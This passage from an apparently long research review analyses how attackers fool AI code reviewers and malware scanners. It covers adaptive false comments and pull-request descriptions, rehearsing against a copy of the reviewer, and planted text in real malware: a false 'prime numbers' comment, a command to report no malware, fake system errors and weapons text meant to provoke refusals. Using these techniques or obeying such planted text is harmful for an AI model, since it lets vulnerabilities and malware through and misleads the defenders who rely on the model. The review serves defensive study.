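False text also becomes more effective when the code changes with it. Gong and colleagues mainly studied attackers who fix what the reviewer complains about but leave a working vulnerability in the code. This approach succeeded in 33 of 159 cases against Sonnet 5, and in 70 when the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer. Allowing only the edits or only the replies produced a much smaller gain, which could have been chance. A partial repair gives the attacker something true to report in the description,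 and a reviewer who confirms the repair may then accept the rest of the explanation.

### False comments in the code

Unlike descriptions, comments stay in the file after the project accepts the change. Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other on whether false comments can hide a vulnerability. Wu and Nita-Rotaru report success rates above 90%, while Thornton found no significant effect.

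Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack adapts to the detector and uses ten styles of false comment, from short notes to invented tool output. They studied a fault in which a program follows a reference to data without checking that the data exists, which usually crashes the program. The attacking model first wrote functions containing this fault, based on places where real projects had fixed one. Each function had to compile and pass any tests the project had, and 125 functions remained after further checks.

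The same model then read the detector's explanation for flagging a function and wrote a false comment in each of the ten styles. If no comment changed the verdict, it revised them for up to five rounds. For comparison, Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried a single fixed comment saying that the data was present. The table gives the share of each detector's original detections that the comments turned into "safe":

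| Detector and underlying model | Fixed comment | Adaptive comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3-4B) | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o-mini) | 2.6% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o) | 17.3% | 100% |

The attack also succeeded 73.1% to 100% of the time on faults in which a program uses memory after releasing it. A much smaller attacking model still changed 77.3% to 97.5% of the verdicts, so writing persuasive comments doesn't seem to require a powerful model.

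The more elaborate detectors were no safer. VulTrial has several copies of a model debate each suspected flaw, with one playing the code's author. In 30% of the successful attacks on it, the copy looking for flaws raised the right concern, but the "author" cited the false comment in reply and the final judges accepted that reply. Vul-RAG looks up similar past vulnerabilities before it decides. In half of the successful attacks on it, the comment changed the search results so that they no longer included the past case behind the original verdict.

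Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested comments that the attacker wrote in advance and never revised. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and gave them to eight models. The main comparison was between each program without comments and the same program with comments that cited invented security reviews and protections elsewhere in the system:

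| Model | Detected without comments | Detected with false comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
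| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, such as detailed sign-offs by named reviewers or references to real security standards, were no better at hiding vulnerabilities in the 30 programs where Thornton tried them. But those programs were unusually easy, and the models found almost all of the vulnerabilities without comments.

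Thornton's design could detect a ten-point loss in the commercial models but might miss a five-point loss. The scoring may also have hidden some cases where the comments deceived a model. A reply counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability, and the false comments often named the vulnerability to deny it. A model that repeated the denial could get credit for a detection. This error can occur only when the program has comments, so it doesn't cancel out, although Thornton argues that any scoring error does because the keywords were the same with and without comments. His check of 14 replies to the elaborate comments found one repeated denial credited as a detection, but the sample is too small to show how common the error was.

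### Adaptation, model or sample?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their different measures. Wu and Nita-Rotaru count how many of a detector's original detections are lost, while Thornton compares total detections, so new detections offset lost ones. By Wu and Nita-Rotaru's measure, Thornton's models lost between 1% and 23% of their original detections, depending on the model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fixed comment removed between 2.6% and 17.3%. The two studies therefore roughly agree about fixed comments, and some of the losses in both are probably random variation.

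That leaves adaptation as the main reason for the 90% figures, though they overstate its effect somewhat because the fixed comment was tried once per function and the adaptive attack up to 60 times. Detectors also gave different verdicts on the same code from run to run, even without an added comment. VulTrial flagged 105 of the 125 unaltered functions in one run and 98 in another, so some functions would probably have passed by chance after repeated attempts.

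It is fairer to compare only first attempts, where a short note that the attacking model wrote in response to the detector's explanation changed about 32% of verdicts and the fixed comment changed about 9%. Tailoring the note therefore helps even before any revision, and repeated attempts change considerably more verdicts.

The comments had no clear overall effect on Thornton's three weaker open models either, so model strength doesn't explain his result. It may explain why adaptive comments in Gong and colleagues' test got only 2 of 159 vulnerabilities past each of two much stronger models. But those models could also run code and read their earlier objections, and the attacker had five attempts instead of 60. Nobody has yet tried the full adaptive attack on a strong model that only reads the code.

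The results also depend on the code tested. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional analysis tools could find every vulnerability in them. Three such tools together found only 13 of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's 125 faults. In most of the 125, the missing data came from outside the function, for example from another function that sometimes returns nothing. A false comment about what that other function guarantees is therefore hard to refute using only the code being judged.

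Two studies tested LLaMA 3.3 with fixed text, which allows a rough comparison. Thornton's comments removed 12 of the model's 72 detections (17%), while the forged metadata in Shahriar and colleagues' attack removed 97%. Shahriar and colleagues used real C and C++ functions, and the model could barely tell the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones. The wording also differed between the studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the code alone, but misleading text is probably less likely to reverse a detection when the model has recognised the flaw than when it is guessing.

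The one program on which Thornton's comments fooled several models fits this pattern. It was a Java program whose permission checks were spread over several steps, so a reviewer had to work out how they combined. Liu and Gao's results also fit. Their false assurances, which concerned checks that a model could look for in the function itself, lowered detection by at most 19 points.

Adaptation seems to matter most, followed by whether the reviewer can settle the question from the code it sees. The amount of reassurance may also matter, as Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* found with comments in malicious code.

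### The attacker can rehearse

An attacker can test a pull request on a copy of the reviewer before submitting it. Many open-source projects publish their reviewer's instructions along with their code, and anyone can run Claude Code with those instructions or open a CodeRabbit account. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, a round of revision cost less than two dollars on average. The project sees only the final version, so it can't tell an honest description from one that took an attacker five attempts to get right.

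Rehearsing an attack on a copy of the reviewer helps more when the copy closely resembles the real one. In the Claude Code test the match was almost perfect, because the attacker had the same software, instructions and underlying model. Rehearsal would be less useful against a project that keeps its instructions private or adds checks that outsiders can't run. How much less is unknown, since an argument that works on one model might well work on another.

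Hiding the reviewer's explanations is another option, but it probably wouldn't help much. Gong and colleagues measured this with attackers who revised the code:

| Feedback the attacker received | Successful attacks on Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 of 159 (11.9%) |
| Verdict and location of the problem | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 of 159 (20.8%) |

More than half of the successes remained when the attacker saw only the reviewer's verdict and not its explanation. An attacker who runs a private copy of the reviewer can also read its explanations even if the project withholds them. Honest contributors need those explanations too. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI agent revised patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agent fixed 8% of them when it knew only the verdict and 21% when it also had the explanation.

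Showing the reviewer earlier versions of a pull request seems more promising, because a persuasive new description then appears next to the objection it is meant to answer. This helps only when the attacker revises in public, and an attacker with a private copy of the reviewer has no reason to do that.

### Human review and other checks

The usual reply to these results is that an AI reviewer is only one safeguard, and *When AI Agrees Too Much* accepts this. The paper didn't test human reviewers, but it predicts that they would find the machine-written descriptions suspicious. That seems plausible for the more extreme descriptions, since few honest contributors attach a mathematical proof to a small code change.

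How much the other safeguards help depends on the vulnerability. If a project has a test for the original flaw, that test should fail when someone reintroduces it. New flaws are harder to catch with tests. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's functions had already passed the available tests, and the three conventional analysers missed nearly 90% of the faults. A human reviewer may be the only remaining check on such code.

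Human reviewers sometimes miss dangerous changes too. In 2024, developers discovered that a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, had hidden malicious code in what looked like routine maintenance. A few years earlier, researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, and some got past its reviewers. Neither case involved fooling an AI reviewer, but a human may review a change less carefully after reading that an AI gave it ten out of ten for security.

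The reply is therefore strongest for projects where somebody reads every change and forms an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict, and weakest for those that automatically accept whatever the AI approves. As an immediate precaution, the researchers suggest that projects could stop using AI security review on pull requests from people they don't trust, because an approval may create false confidence. I think that goes too far. Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 vulnerable changes when nobody argued for them, and a project that switched it off would lose those warnings. Projects would keep most of the benefit if they investigated rejections and didn't treat approvals as evidence of safety.

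## What have attackers written into real malware, and has it worked?

Attackers have put false descriptions, commands, imitation error messages and requests for help with nuclear weapons into malware, apparently for AI models to read. It is unknown whether this has ever helped them in a real attack, because the published accounts name no security product that missed malware as a result. The best evidence that it can help comes from tests by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, in which the most effective techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of runs.

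### A false description and a failed command

FRUITSHELL, a script from about January 2025, is the earliest case that Talos lists. It is a reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker's and run the commands the attacker types. The script assembles the connection from variables with names like "apple" and "banana". *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a two-line comment, addressed to AI models, at the top of the script. According to the comment, the script only generates prime numbers, is not malicious and doesn't need analysis, but none of the code generates prime numbers.

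This comment is deceptive context because it misstates the script's purpose, though its remark about analysis also works as a mild instruction. It isn't a very good cover story, because an interest in prime numbers doesn't explain why the script connects to another computer. The best stories in Choi and colleagues' experiment explained the malware's suspicious features. A model that reads the whole script can also detect that the description is wrong. The comment is probably most useful against a tool that reads only the first lines or gives more weight to comments than to code.

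FRUITSHELL's author may not have been a criminal. Fetterman notes that Google's threat intelligence group reported the script as active in the wild, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a tool for penetration testers. Both could be right, since the script is on GitHub, where anyone can copy it.

The second case is a program named Skynet, which an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program contained text telling a model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware.

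Check Point gave the program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the command and continued their analysis. The text might still work on other models, but direct commands also did badly in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

Skynet seemed unfinished. It set up resources that it never used and printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point therefore treats it as a prototype and only speculates about why the author included the command. In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, Check Point's Eli Smadja called the malware "naive" but expected attackers' methods to improve.

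### The same comment in unrelated malware

FRUITSHELL's comment reappeared in other scripts, although Check Point described malware writing as a conservative craft in which a new trick may appear once and then disappear. Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first reached VirusTotal, Talos found the comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. The nine ranged from simple to advanced. None was a variant of FRUITSHELL, so their writers had copied only the comment.

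Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to a named instructor of red teaming (simulating attacks with the target's permission). The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. It is probably the comment in FRUITSHELL, though the article doesn't mention FRUITSHELL by name.

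The copying shows that several attackers thought an AI model might read their files, but not that the comment works. An attacker rarely learns why a file escaped detection, and adding a comment takes almost no effort and can't break the script.

Fetterman's study, published in October 2026, covers 84 samples from the FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE malware families, dated January 2025 to July 2026. He calls the techniques easy to add but inconsistent, and reports a success rate of about 35% for the best of them.

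The 35% is hard to compare with the suppression rates in earlier experiments. An outcome in the attacker's favour could be a "benign" label, a milder rating or an abandoned analysis. Ordinary mistakes by the models may also account for part of the 35%.

The choice of model probably matters too. Choi and colleagues' full cover story fooled one model on most files but never got a "benign" label from two others, so an average across several models may not describe any of them well.

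A rate per run also doesn't show whether repeated checks would help. Suppose the text has a 35% chance of misleading the model each time it reads a file, independently of the other readings. A tool that read every file three times and flagged it after any one "malicious" verdict would miss about 4% (0.35³) of the files it would have caught without the text. But if the text always misleads the model on 35% of the files and never on the rest, reading them three times doesn't help. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

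### Imitation error messages

A more elaborate attempt appeared in macOS.Gaslight, a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links the program with high confidence to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 false system messages.

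An analysis tool typically extracts readable text from a program and inserts it into a prompt, with markers that separate it from the tool's instructions. Gaslight surrounds its false messages with similar markers, so that the messages seem to come from the tool. They report that the model's login has expired, memory and disk space have run out, and operations keep failing. An agent that treated these errors as real might reasonably stop the analysis. Other messages falsely warn of security flaws, which might lead a model to refuse to continue.

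This is structural mimicry, but the false statements describe the state of the tool rather than the malware. Such errors are common enough to be believable. SentinelLABS also considers the number of messages new, because the earlier cases it compares used a single block of text.

SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. When it wrote the report in June, the static engines on VirusTotal didn't detect the file, but this is little evidence that the messages work, because such engines mostly don't use a language model and would have missed the file for other reasons.

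Gaslight also uses an old-fashioned false name. The entry that restarts the malware has a label like those of Apple's own system services, which could mislead a person as easily as a model.

### Text about weapons

Some attackers have tried to make the model refuse to continue its analysis. In June 2026, the security company Socket found malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, that began with a long comment. According to the Russian magazine Xakep, such comments included fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's explanation that the comment came before the malicious code because some tools give a model the beginning of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted. The model might then refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it got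 to the malware.

The packages belonged to a wider series of attacks that included the worms Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. Attackers in this series and in a separate incident tried several ways of stopping an AI reader:

| Where researchers found the text | What the attacker wrote | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | False system instructions and text about weapons | A refusal or an early verdict |
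| Python packages in the same campaign | A command to disregard the malicious code | A report that the package is clean |
| Leaked Shai-Hulud code | A special string associated with Anthropic | Stopping Claude Code from analysing the file |
| A JavaScript package | One stock phrase, repeated tens of thousands of times | Using up the amount of text that the model can read |

None of these texts offers an innocent explanation for the code. Most of them make no claim that could be true or false, so by that test they aren't deceptive context, although a fake system instruction does misrepresent who wrote it.

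The same approach then appeared in an attack on an organisation in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by ESET, the Slovak security company that named the technique, describes a script used by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. The script downloads MATCHBOIL, a program used only by this group, which installs further malware. A comment in the script asks for help making a nuclear weapon. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so ESET concludes that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system.

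That conclusion seems right and is consistent with the group's other recent attacks, in which its malware checked whether analysis tools such as IDA and Wireshark were running. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI* (2026) adds that UAC-0099 typically targets transport and energy companies and has passed targets to Sandworm. GuardBreaker is therefore better evidence of real use than Skynet, whose author may only have been experimenting.

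This case doesn't show that the technique worked either. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) pointed out in September that public reporting named no model or product that the technique had defeated. ESET, Help Net Security and Xakep don't name one either. The target might not have used an AI scanner, or its scanner might have ignored the comment.

The clearest claim that such text has worked comes from the security vendor xorlab, which writes that a research project called Whisper fooled specific AI analysis systems. xorlab also says that early samples achieved little and that no single text has emerged that works on all of these systems. This is a vendor's brief summary, so it adds only a little to the evidence from Talos's tests.

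### How a refusal becomes a missed detection

The software around the model determines what happens after a refusal. If a scanner blocks only packages that the model classifies as malicious, it will let a package through when the model refuses, because a refusal contains no verdict.

If a scanner normally flags 90 of 100 malicious packages, and text about weapons makes the model refuse to judge 30 of those 90, the scanner's recall falls from 90% to 60%. The suppression rate doesn't rise, because the model hasn't labelled any more packages benign, so a team that tracked only false "benign" verdicts would miss the drop.

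Analyzing only part of a file can have the same result. In the JavaScript package, the repeated phrase came before the malicious code, so a tool that cuts off long files at a fixed length would give the model only the phrase. The model could then correctly report that its input contained nothing harmful. ESET warns that unusual or awkwardly structured files could also cause a tool to read only part of them.

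A stricter scanner could hold back every package it has no verdict on. It would not miss the 30, but a person would have to examine them. In an August 2026 newsletter, Cisco Talos argues that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that waiting for a person to step in may give an intruder time to finish. An attacker could also add forbidden text to many harmless files to lengthen the review queue, though none of the reported cases involved this.

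The newsletter blames the companies that supply the models, because they set safety rules that a security team can't suspend during an investigation. It proposes that each team control its own restrictions. That would remove some refusals, but suppliers have reason to be careful about giving a model with fewer safeguards to people who claim to be defenders.

Supplier control also matters because a refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter run by the supplier. The model may treat a comment about nuclear weapons as harmless if the tool clearly marks it as data. But a filter that blocks certain subjects may reject the request however well the model understands the comment, and better instructions to the model would not help in that case.

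Models also fail to answer when no attacker is involved. Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. A refusal therefore does not prove that somebody planted text in a file. If a tool often refuses, staff may get used to dismissing refusals and overlook one that an attacker caused. BugsToday's advice never to treat a refusal as a clean verdict applies whether or not an attacker caused the refusal.

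### How common is it?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much malware contains text for AI readers. Talos's figure of 84 is a count of the samples it found over a year and a half, not a share of all malware. Other researchers have found more. Cloudflare, for example, has described malicious scripts that contain notices to AI.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples of malware with any connection to AI, collected by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on its customers' machines. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

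The survey bears only indirectly on this question because it covers malware that uses AI, was written with AI or borrows an AI brand, and doesn't count text meant for AI readers. Its records from customers' machines also end in June 2025, before most of the cases described here. Figures from the security company Sophos are more recent but just as broad. In the year to June 2026, Sophos confirmed hostile AI activity in 34 of the 86 cases its staff had tagged for AI.

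Unit 42's warning about public collections is still useful because many files on VirusTotal come from researchers and security teams, and no attacker ever used them. Some of the text found in malware could have the same origin. FRUITSHELL, for example, may have begun as a tool for penetration testers. The GuardBreaker script, however, came from an actual attack.

The 12 samples also show that attackers still rely on ordinary disguises. The samples belonged to five malware families. Attackers disguised one family as a recipe application, another as an installer signed in the name of Dropbox, and a third as a component of a Chinese security product. The recipe application reached more than 50 organisations.

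The program's digital signature initially suppressed static detection because the file appeared to be legitimately signed. Behavioural analysis then flagged it because few other programs in the organisation came from that signer and its contents looked compressed or encrypted. Unit 42, the vendor, says its own products stopped the program on every protected machine. The case shows false context misleading an automated check in real attacks, at least temporarily, but the check was not a language model and the attackers did not have to write anything for an AI to read.

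### Can the text give the malware away?

Fetterman argues that text meant to influence a model must be in plain text and can therefore always be detected. This puts attackers at a disadvantage, because they can encrypt the rest of a program until it runs but must leave this text readable to the model. The security tool can search any text before giving it to the model.

Talos does this on a large scale with CAIRN, a free tool that searches descriptive data about files without downloading or running them. It looks for embedded prompts, the web addresses of AI services and text written to mislead AI scanners. CAIRN sorts its results into three levels. Files at the first level are confirmed only to contain text related to AI. Those at the second contain combinations of features that suggest the AI component works, and those at the third are malware that researchers have already confirmed and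 named.

FRUITSHELL's comment is easy to find in this way because it addresses AI models directly and other attackers copied it word for word. A request for help with a nuclear weapon is also a strong warning sign in a script that installs software. Attackers who add such text may make their malware easier to detect, provided someone looks for the text. Socket noted that the long comment in the Python packages did not stop pattern matching, behavioural rules or other conventional methods from working.

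But readable text isn't always recognisable as an attack. An attacker can reword a comment to avoid a search for exact phrases. Searching for any mention of AI would also find harmless files, since many programmers now leave notes in their code for AI coding assistants.

A false description that doesn't address AI models is even harder to find. If FRUITSHELL's author had written only that the script generated prime numbers, the comment would have looked like thousands of others.

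Researchers find text written for AI readers largely by searching for commands, forbidden subjects and direct mentions of AI, so their reports mostly describe those techniques. Ordinary-looking false descriptions could be rare in malware, or common but uncounted. To find them, a defender has to compare each description with what the code does.

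## Does more false reassurance work better?

Adding more false reassurance to malicious code generally doesn't hide it better, and large amounts tend to make models more suspicious. The main evidence is an experiment in which Cloudflare (2026) inserted up to 1,000 false safety notices into known malicious scripts. Models missed most of the very large files even without any notices, so file size probably explains the experiment's best-known result, that reassurance works best when it makes up less than 1% of a file.

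### A script full of notices

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network. In March 2026, its threat research team noticed a surge in Workers acting as proxies, which relay other people's traffic and hide where it comes from. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI code reviewers, written in English and several other languages, including Spanish, Croatian and Estonian. According to the notices, the script belonged to a legitimate private project, did routine web page tasks and caused no harm.

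Cloudflare calls this indirect prompt injection, but the notices mainly made a false claim about the script's purpose and didn't tell the reviewer to do anything. Like FRUITSHELL's comment about prime numbers, they were a weak cover story because they didn't explain why the script relays traffic. Cloudflare found the script during routine analysis and doesn't report that the notices fooled any tool.

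### How the researchers tested it

The first test used code excerpts of about 1,500 words, each with the notices in a block at the top. Most of the cheaper models treated the code as more suspicious. The researchers then ran a larger test, because a real reviewer usually reads the whole script and an attacker can scatter comments through it.

The researchers took 100 Worker scripts that Cloudflare's blocking rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Fifty-two were phishing pages, 35 were proxies, and the rest involved file hosting or streaming abuse. They tested 23 variants of each script, inserting between 1 and 1,000 comments, in five languages, at random points between statements. Seven models then labelled each script malicious or benign. Each model received as much of the script as it could process at once, a limit that ranged from 376 kilobytes (KB) to 2.8 megabytes (MB) across the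 models.

Cloudflare reports a total of 18,400 calls, but testing 100 scripts in 23 variants on seven models would take only 16,100. Eight models would take exactly 18,400. Cloudflare also counts 789 valid answers on the unaltered scripts, but seven models could give at most 700 if each ran once. Cloudflare may have left a model out of its tables or run one twice.

Cloudflare was studying its own problem, and it tested its customers' scripts on models it hosts. It didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or tell whether newer versions behave differently. Company policy also sometimes determines whether a script counts as abusive, so a model that labels a proxy harmless may have interpreted the code correctly but lacked the information that Cloudflare forbids it.

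### Twenty comments and a thousand

These are the shares of scripts that each model flagged, with comments in English:

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
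| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68.0% | 67.4% | 74.6% |

Twenty comments greatly reduced detection in only one model, non-frontier 1. The average detection rate for the other six rose from 64.3% to 67.5%. Every model flagged more scripts with 1,000 comments than with 20, although two still flagged fewer than with none. Cloudflare attributes the increase to a "repetition alarm", meaning the models treated the mass of safety claims as a sign of fraud.

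Some of the increase may be artificial. With 1,000 comments, frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from at least one of its tables and doesn't say how many there were. Suppose a model flags 67 of 100 scripts, and adding 1,000 comments stops it from giving a usable answer on 12 of the 33 it missed. If those 12 are excluded, its detection rate rises to 67 out of 88, or 76%, although it flags the same 67 scripts. That would be enough to produce frontier model 1's result even if the comments didn't make the model more likely to flag a script.

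The language of the comments affected detection in some models. Non-frontier model 3 flagged 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% with 1,000 Russian comments, and its output described the use of Russian as a sign of social engineering. Non-frontier model 2 flagged scripts most often when the comments were in English. Compared with English, Estonian lowered detection by 3 to 6 points in five models and raised it in the other two.

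Most of these differences amount to only a few scripts, and with seven models and five languages, some large gaps are likely to appear by chance. Cloudflare also reports that frontier model 2 was biased against Chinese and Arabic comments, but in its figures that model flagged 69% of scripts with Chinese comments, 67% with Arabic and 68% with English.

### Is reassurance strongest below 1% of a file?

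Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up. Average detection was 67.3% without comments and 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% for comments between 1% and 10%, and to about 98% or 99% above 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a little reassurance makes a model more likely to label a file "benign", but a lot alerts it to the attack. The trade magazine Techzine reported that detection "nearly halves" below 1%, but the fall from 67.3% to 53.3% is about a fifth.

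The trouble is that each group contains a different mix of scripts. Suppose an attacker adds 20 comments of 200 characters each. They make up about 8% of a 50 KB script but less than 0.1% of a 5 MB script. Large files can therefore take many comments and stay below 1%, while small ones soon leave that group. Cloudflare's figures by size show how much this matters:

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
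|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives the detection rate for the same 100 scripts at each dose. Without comments, it is

(36 × 94.1 + 18 × 100.0 + 3 × 70.8 + 10 × 70.0 + 33 × 17.6) / 100 = 66.8%

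The same calculation gives 65.1% with one comment and 66.9% with twenty. On average, then, small doses of reassurance changed almost nothing.

File size alone could explain the 53.3% detection rate. Cloudflare lists 4,072 valid answers on scripts with English comments, including 2,528 where comments made up less than 1% of the script. About a third of the scripts were over 3 MB, so they should account for roughly 1,340 of the 4,072 answers. If nearly all of those were below 1%, they made up about 53% of the below-1% group. Without comments, detection was 17.6% for scripts over 3 MB and 91.0% for all others, so a group with that mix would have a detection rate of about 52% even if the comments had no effect. The estimate is rough because 1,000 comments would push some large files above 1% and Cloudflare's table has no row for 10% to 25%, but it suggests that persuasion explains little of the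 result.

The near-perfect detection when comments made up more than 25% of a file has a similar explanation. Comments reach that share most easily in small files, and models already flagged 96% of scripts under 500 KB without comments. Detection of these scripts had little room to rise, so they can account for only about 2 of the 7 points by which 1,000 comments raised average detection. The rest of the increase must have come from larger scripts, unless the missing answers produced it.

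Part of Cloudflare's claim holds up. In files over 3 MB, 20 comments coincided with a fall in the detection rate from 17.6% to 12.3%. Across seven models, that is about 12 fewer detections out of 231, which could be chance or a small real effect. A better test would track how each model's verdict on the same script changes as the share of comments grows. Cloudflare presumably has the data for this but hasn't published it.

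The size figures also make the one large success harder to interpret. Non-frontier model 1 flagged 90 of the 100 unaltered scripts, so if it gave a usable answer on all of them, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 files over 3 MB. It could read at most 376 KB, or about an eighth of such a file. The other models flagged no more than about one in ten of these files. Non-frontier model 1 may have been unusually good at recognising malicious code from a fragment, or it may have flagged large, dense files whatever they contained. Cloudflare included no harmless scripts, so the false positive rate is unknown. If the model was flagging almost everything, the comments may have mostly removed detections that were correct only by chance.

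### Why repetition stops helping

Research outside security gives some idea of why the thousandth notice may add nothing to the first few. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, asked six small open models a question and followed it with the same suggested answer up to 1,000 times. They tracked the gap between the model's scores for two answers:

g(N) = score of the suggested answer − score of the original answer, after N repetitions

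The model prefers the suggested answer when g(N) is above zero. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a common model design, g(N) approaches a limit as N grows. Roughly, the model takes a weighted average over the text it reads, and once hundreds of identical copies make up most of that average, another copy hardly changes it. The limit depends on the question and the model. If the limit is below zero, no amount of repetition will make the model prefer the suggested answer. Using an estimate of the limit, they correctly predicted whether the answer would change in about 80% to 86% of cases, averaged over the models.

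The proof assumes identical copies in an unbroken row and a model that can read unlimited text, whereas Cloudflare's comments were scattered through code. It explains why repetition stops helping, but not why it might backfire. Backfiring probably depends on the model detecting that the repetition is odd. Honest programmers rarely write hundreds of notices saying their code is harmless. They also rarely state their credentials in a comment, and Claude Code treated a comment that did so as suspicious in the pull request experiment.

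Models differ in how they react to repeated claims. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models five simulated social media feeds, with one claim appearing in every feed. The models then rated the truth of that claim and three new ones. Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, rated repeated claims as truer, much as people do. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated them no truer and was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

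Cloudflare's experiment mostly tests the effect of the amount of generic reassurance. A script inserted the comments at random, and Cloudflare says a real attacker's text might be subtler. A single comment explaining the suspicious line beneath it could work much better than 20 general notices, as the tailored pull request descriptions did.

### Hiding code in bulk

Cloudflare concludes more broadly that bulk hides malicious code better than false statements do. Its figures on file size are consistent with this, but they combine two problems. One is truncation, where the tool cuts off part of the file before the model reads it. No model in the experiment could take in more than 2.8 MB, so every file over 3 MB was truncated. The other is dilution, where the model receives the malicious lines but overlooks them among harmless ones. Cloudflare reports that models missed malicious code even in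 files that fit, but doesn't say how often.

The large scripts may have been harder for reasons besides their size. Many contained whole libraries for building web pages or cryptocurrency applications, and the kinds of abuse they hid may have differed from those in the small scripts. To measure the effect of size, a researcher has to show a model the same malicious code with different amounts of other code around it.

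Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, did this with 50 malicious JavaScript projects and DeepSeek-V3. They counted inputs that were too long separately, so their miss rates cover only code that the model received in full:

| What the model received | Too long to read | Missed among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 14% | 16.3% |
| Only files with security-sensitive operations | 4% | 14.6% |
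| Only the malicious logic | 0% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that dilution happens without truncation, though it rests on only seven missed projects out of 43. In each of the other four languages tested, the model missed at most one project at any level. The comparison also favors the shortest input, because people who already knew the malicious code's location had extracted it by hand, and a scanner would have to find it first.

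A flaw's position in a file can matter as well as the amount of false reassurance. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) placed the same vulnerable lines at different positions in files of different sizes. The models, including GPT-4 and others of its generation, tended to miss flaws near the end of long files. Splitting files into smaller pieces raised average recall by more than 37%.

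Longer input can hurt a model's performance even when the added text is blank. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant text with blank space, and two small open models still did worse on general tasks as the input grew. But realistic filler may hide an attack better than blank filler does. In *Confidently Wrong*, a harmless document hid a planted instruction from detectors, while neutral padding of the same length raised one detector's alarm score. An attacker who hides malware inside a genuine library adds both length and harmless content.

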